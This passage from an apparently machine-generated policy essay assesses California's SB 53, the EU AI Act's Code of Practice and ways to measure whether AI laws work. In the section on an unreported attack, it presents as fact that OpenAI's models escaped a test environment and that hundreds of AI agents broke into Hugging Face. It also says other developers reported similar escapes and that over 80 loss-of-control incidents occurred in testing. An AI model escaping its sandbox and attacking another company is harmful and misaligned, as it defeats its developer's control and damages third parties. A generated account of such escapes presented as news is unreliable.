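The best evidence is Anthropic's compliance framework. Anthropic wrote this second, thinner document for the state and kept its detailed one voluntary, so the law didn't weaken an existing promise. Companies may do this more often in future than openly weaken their commitments, because it lets them keep impressive commitments for customers and staff while giving prosecutors little to enforce. But SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company could still get into trouble for a voluntary policy it had no intention of following.

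Four documents from two companies are too few to settle the question. A proper comparison would use every version of every developer's framework since 2023, with readers who don't know the dates sorting each commitment as firm ("we will not release"), conditional ("we will not release unless") or vague ("we will consider"). If firm commitments were already declining at the same rate before Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, competition would be the better explanation. A sudden drop around January 2026, mainly in the documents that SB 53 makes enforceable, would suggest that the law was the cause. Since developers must publish changes to their frameworks and the reasons for them, this study should become easier each year.

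### An attack that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the most serious AI incident of SB 53's first year. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Under SB 53, loss of control over a model or unauthorized access to its weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts without any injury, but only if it subverts the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an event that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In the state's view, an incident in which hundreds of AI agents broke into another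 company for two and a half days met none of these criteria.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have fit the break-in better. It would have required reports of a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed it. OpenAI might still not have reported the break-in under SB 1047, because its lawyers could have disputed that the risk had increased.

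OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta described similar escapes days later. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, although it had not supported the bill until Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* gives the proposed wording, which covers conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but it would seem to leave out a model that disabled its own developer's monitoring, which involves no third party. Newsom's executive order in September listed reports on loss of control among the measures to study, so the gap remained.

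Voluntary disclosure was incomplete. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's later complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that the company reported these incidents itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been trivial, but the public had heard of at most a third of them, and the state obtained the larger number through an investigation.

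If a broader reporting duty covered six developers that each had 80 such incidents a year, the state would receive 480 reports and have to pick out the few that mattered. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list this sorting among the early choices California has to make. The number of critical incidents reported so far is not public, because the law keeps individual reports confidential and the state's duty to publish anonymized summaries starts only in January 2027.

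### California turns to older laws

Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and sued it on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance, which are legal claims much older than SB 53, and press accounts of the complaint mention no claim under that law. Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

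OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major developer had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also denied that the company had stonewalled investigators. No court has ruled on the allegations.

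The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it instead counted a violation for each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The same conduct could therefore cost OpenAI almost nothing or more than a European fine, depending on how a judge counts violations. A company cannot plan around a penalty that uncertain, although it will be aware of the upper end.

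California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. In terms of Becker's rule, that would tie the penalty to the gain instead of fixing it in advance. The gain would be hard to calculate, because a model in a test environment brings in no revenue, and its later revenue depends on much more than a few weeks saved on security.

Of California's requests in its suit against OpenAI, a court order is the most likely to change what the company does. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that a judge could require better monitoring and other safeguards, and that the evidence OpenAI must hand over could give a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this account could be lost if the parties settle before trial. Any order is probably months or years away. OpenAI released GPT-6.2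 Astra the day after California sued, so the suit had no visible effect on that launch.

The suit weakens the suspicion that California's large financial interest in the AI industry would keep the state from enforcing the law against it. An August report cited by the Los Angeles Times put venture capital for AI in the state at $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued, but he did so after a notorious attack on another company, which made the case much easier to bring than one over a missing safeguard that had not yet hurt anyone.

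### The European Union's first months of enforcement

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. Before it evaluates a model, fines the provider or orders a withdrawal, it can request documents and information and offer to discuss the matter. The Commission can also punish providers for refusing access or giving false information, which removes a way of avoiding enforcement that remains under New York's hiring law.

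No formal request, fine or withdrawal order against a frontier developer appears to be public so far. This is weak evidence of how active the Commission has been, because it can request information confidentially and has had these powers for only four months. Providers also have until August 2027 to make models compliant if the models were on the European market before August 2025, though most models that frontier developers now promote are newer.

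For the more detailed duties, the Commission relies on a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while those that refuse must show it some other way and can expect more questions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it must still comply with the Act.

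Signatories to the safety chapter commit to more than SB 53 requires. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, generally by the time of release. They also agree to let qualified outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find an evaluator. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. That description seems to fit the attack on Hugging Face much better than California's definition does. However, the Act's duties concern models on the European market, and the main OpenAI model in the attack was an internal research model.

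The Code may therefore have changed testing as well as documents, if developers hired outside evaluators because of it. But OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with METR and government testers before the Code was written. Whether a company signed is also a poor measure of the Code's effect, since companies that already met most of its terms had the least reason to refuse. If Meta now tested less than Google, that would probably reflect how the two companies already differed before July 2025.

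American and European rules also don't fully match. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments broadly agree on the general approach but disagree on definitions and scope. These differences mean extra paperwork for developers, but they are useful to researchers because they create groups of models that one law covers and another doesn't.

### How to find out whether a law works

The natural way to measure a law's effect is to compare developers just above and just below its threshold, since they should be much alike apart from the law. But hardly any developers stay near SB 53's obvious threshold, $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic's revenue was below it in 2024 and more than nine times the threshold in 2025. A company growing that fast also changes in many ways unrelated to the law.

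Comparing models would work better than comparing companies, because there are more models. Researchers could take models slightly above and slightly below the EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations and compare the length of their safety tests, the number of outside evaluators, the safeguards at launch and the time between the end of training and release. They would first have to check whether developers were avoiding the threshold. Finding 12 models just under it and three just above it would probably mean that some developers had limited training to escape the duties, much as Gujarat's auditors reported readings just under the pollution limit. The two groups would then not be comparable.

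That study would show how the law affects mid-sized models. The most capable models are far above the threshold, and they have no exempt rivals to be compared with. The best available comparison for them is between the same company's practices at different times, but a developer that tested for longer in 2026 might have done so without any law, because its models had become more dangerous. Comparing regions doesn't solve this, because a company usually sells the same model everywhere, and a safeguard it adds for EU regulators also protects people in Texas.

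Hiring software is easier to study because many employers recruit on both sides of New York City's border, and only the jobs in the city fall under Local Law 144. Researchers could send matched applications for similar jobs in Manhattan and Jersey City and check whether the gap between groups shrank more on the New York side after July 2023. Employers that use one tool in both places would make the law look weaker than it is, so the researchers would need to know which tools each employer used where.

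For frontier models, regulators could create the missing data. Each developer would confidentially register its planned release date and safeguards before the final tests, then register the results and what it actually did. If a testing mandate changes decisions, bad results should lead to delays or added safeguards more often than good ones do. If launches slipped by an average of 20 days after a bad result and two days after a good one, the tests would be affecting decisions. If that gap widened after a new law took effect, that would be a reason to credit the law. If six developers each released five models a year and a fifth of those models had bad results, the register would gain only six informative cases a year. A reliable answer would take several years, and developers would have to start registering their plans before the next law takes effect.
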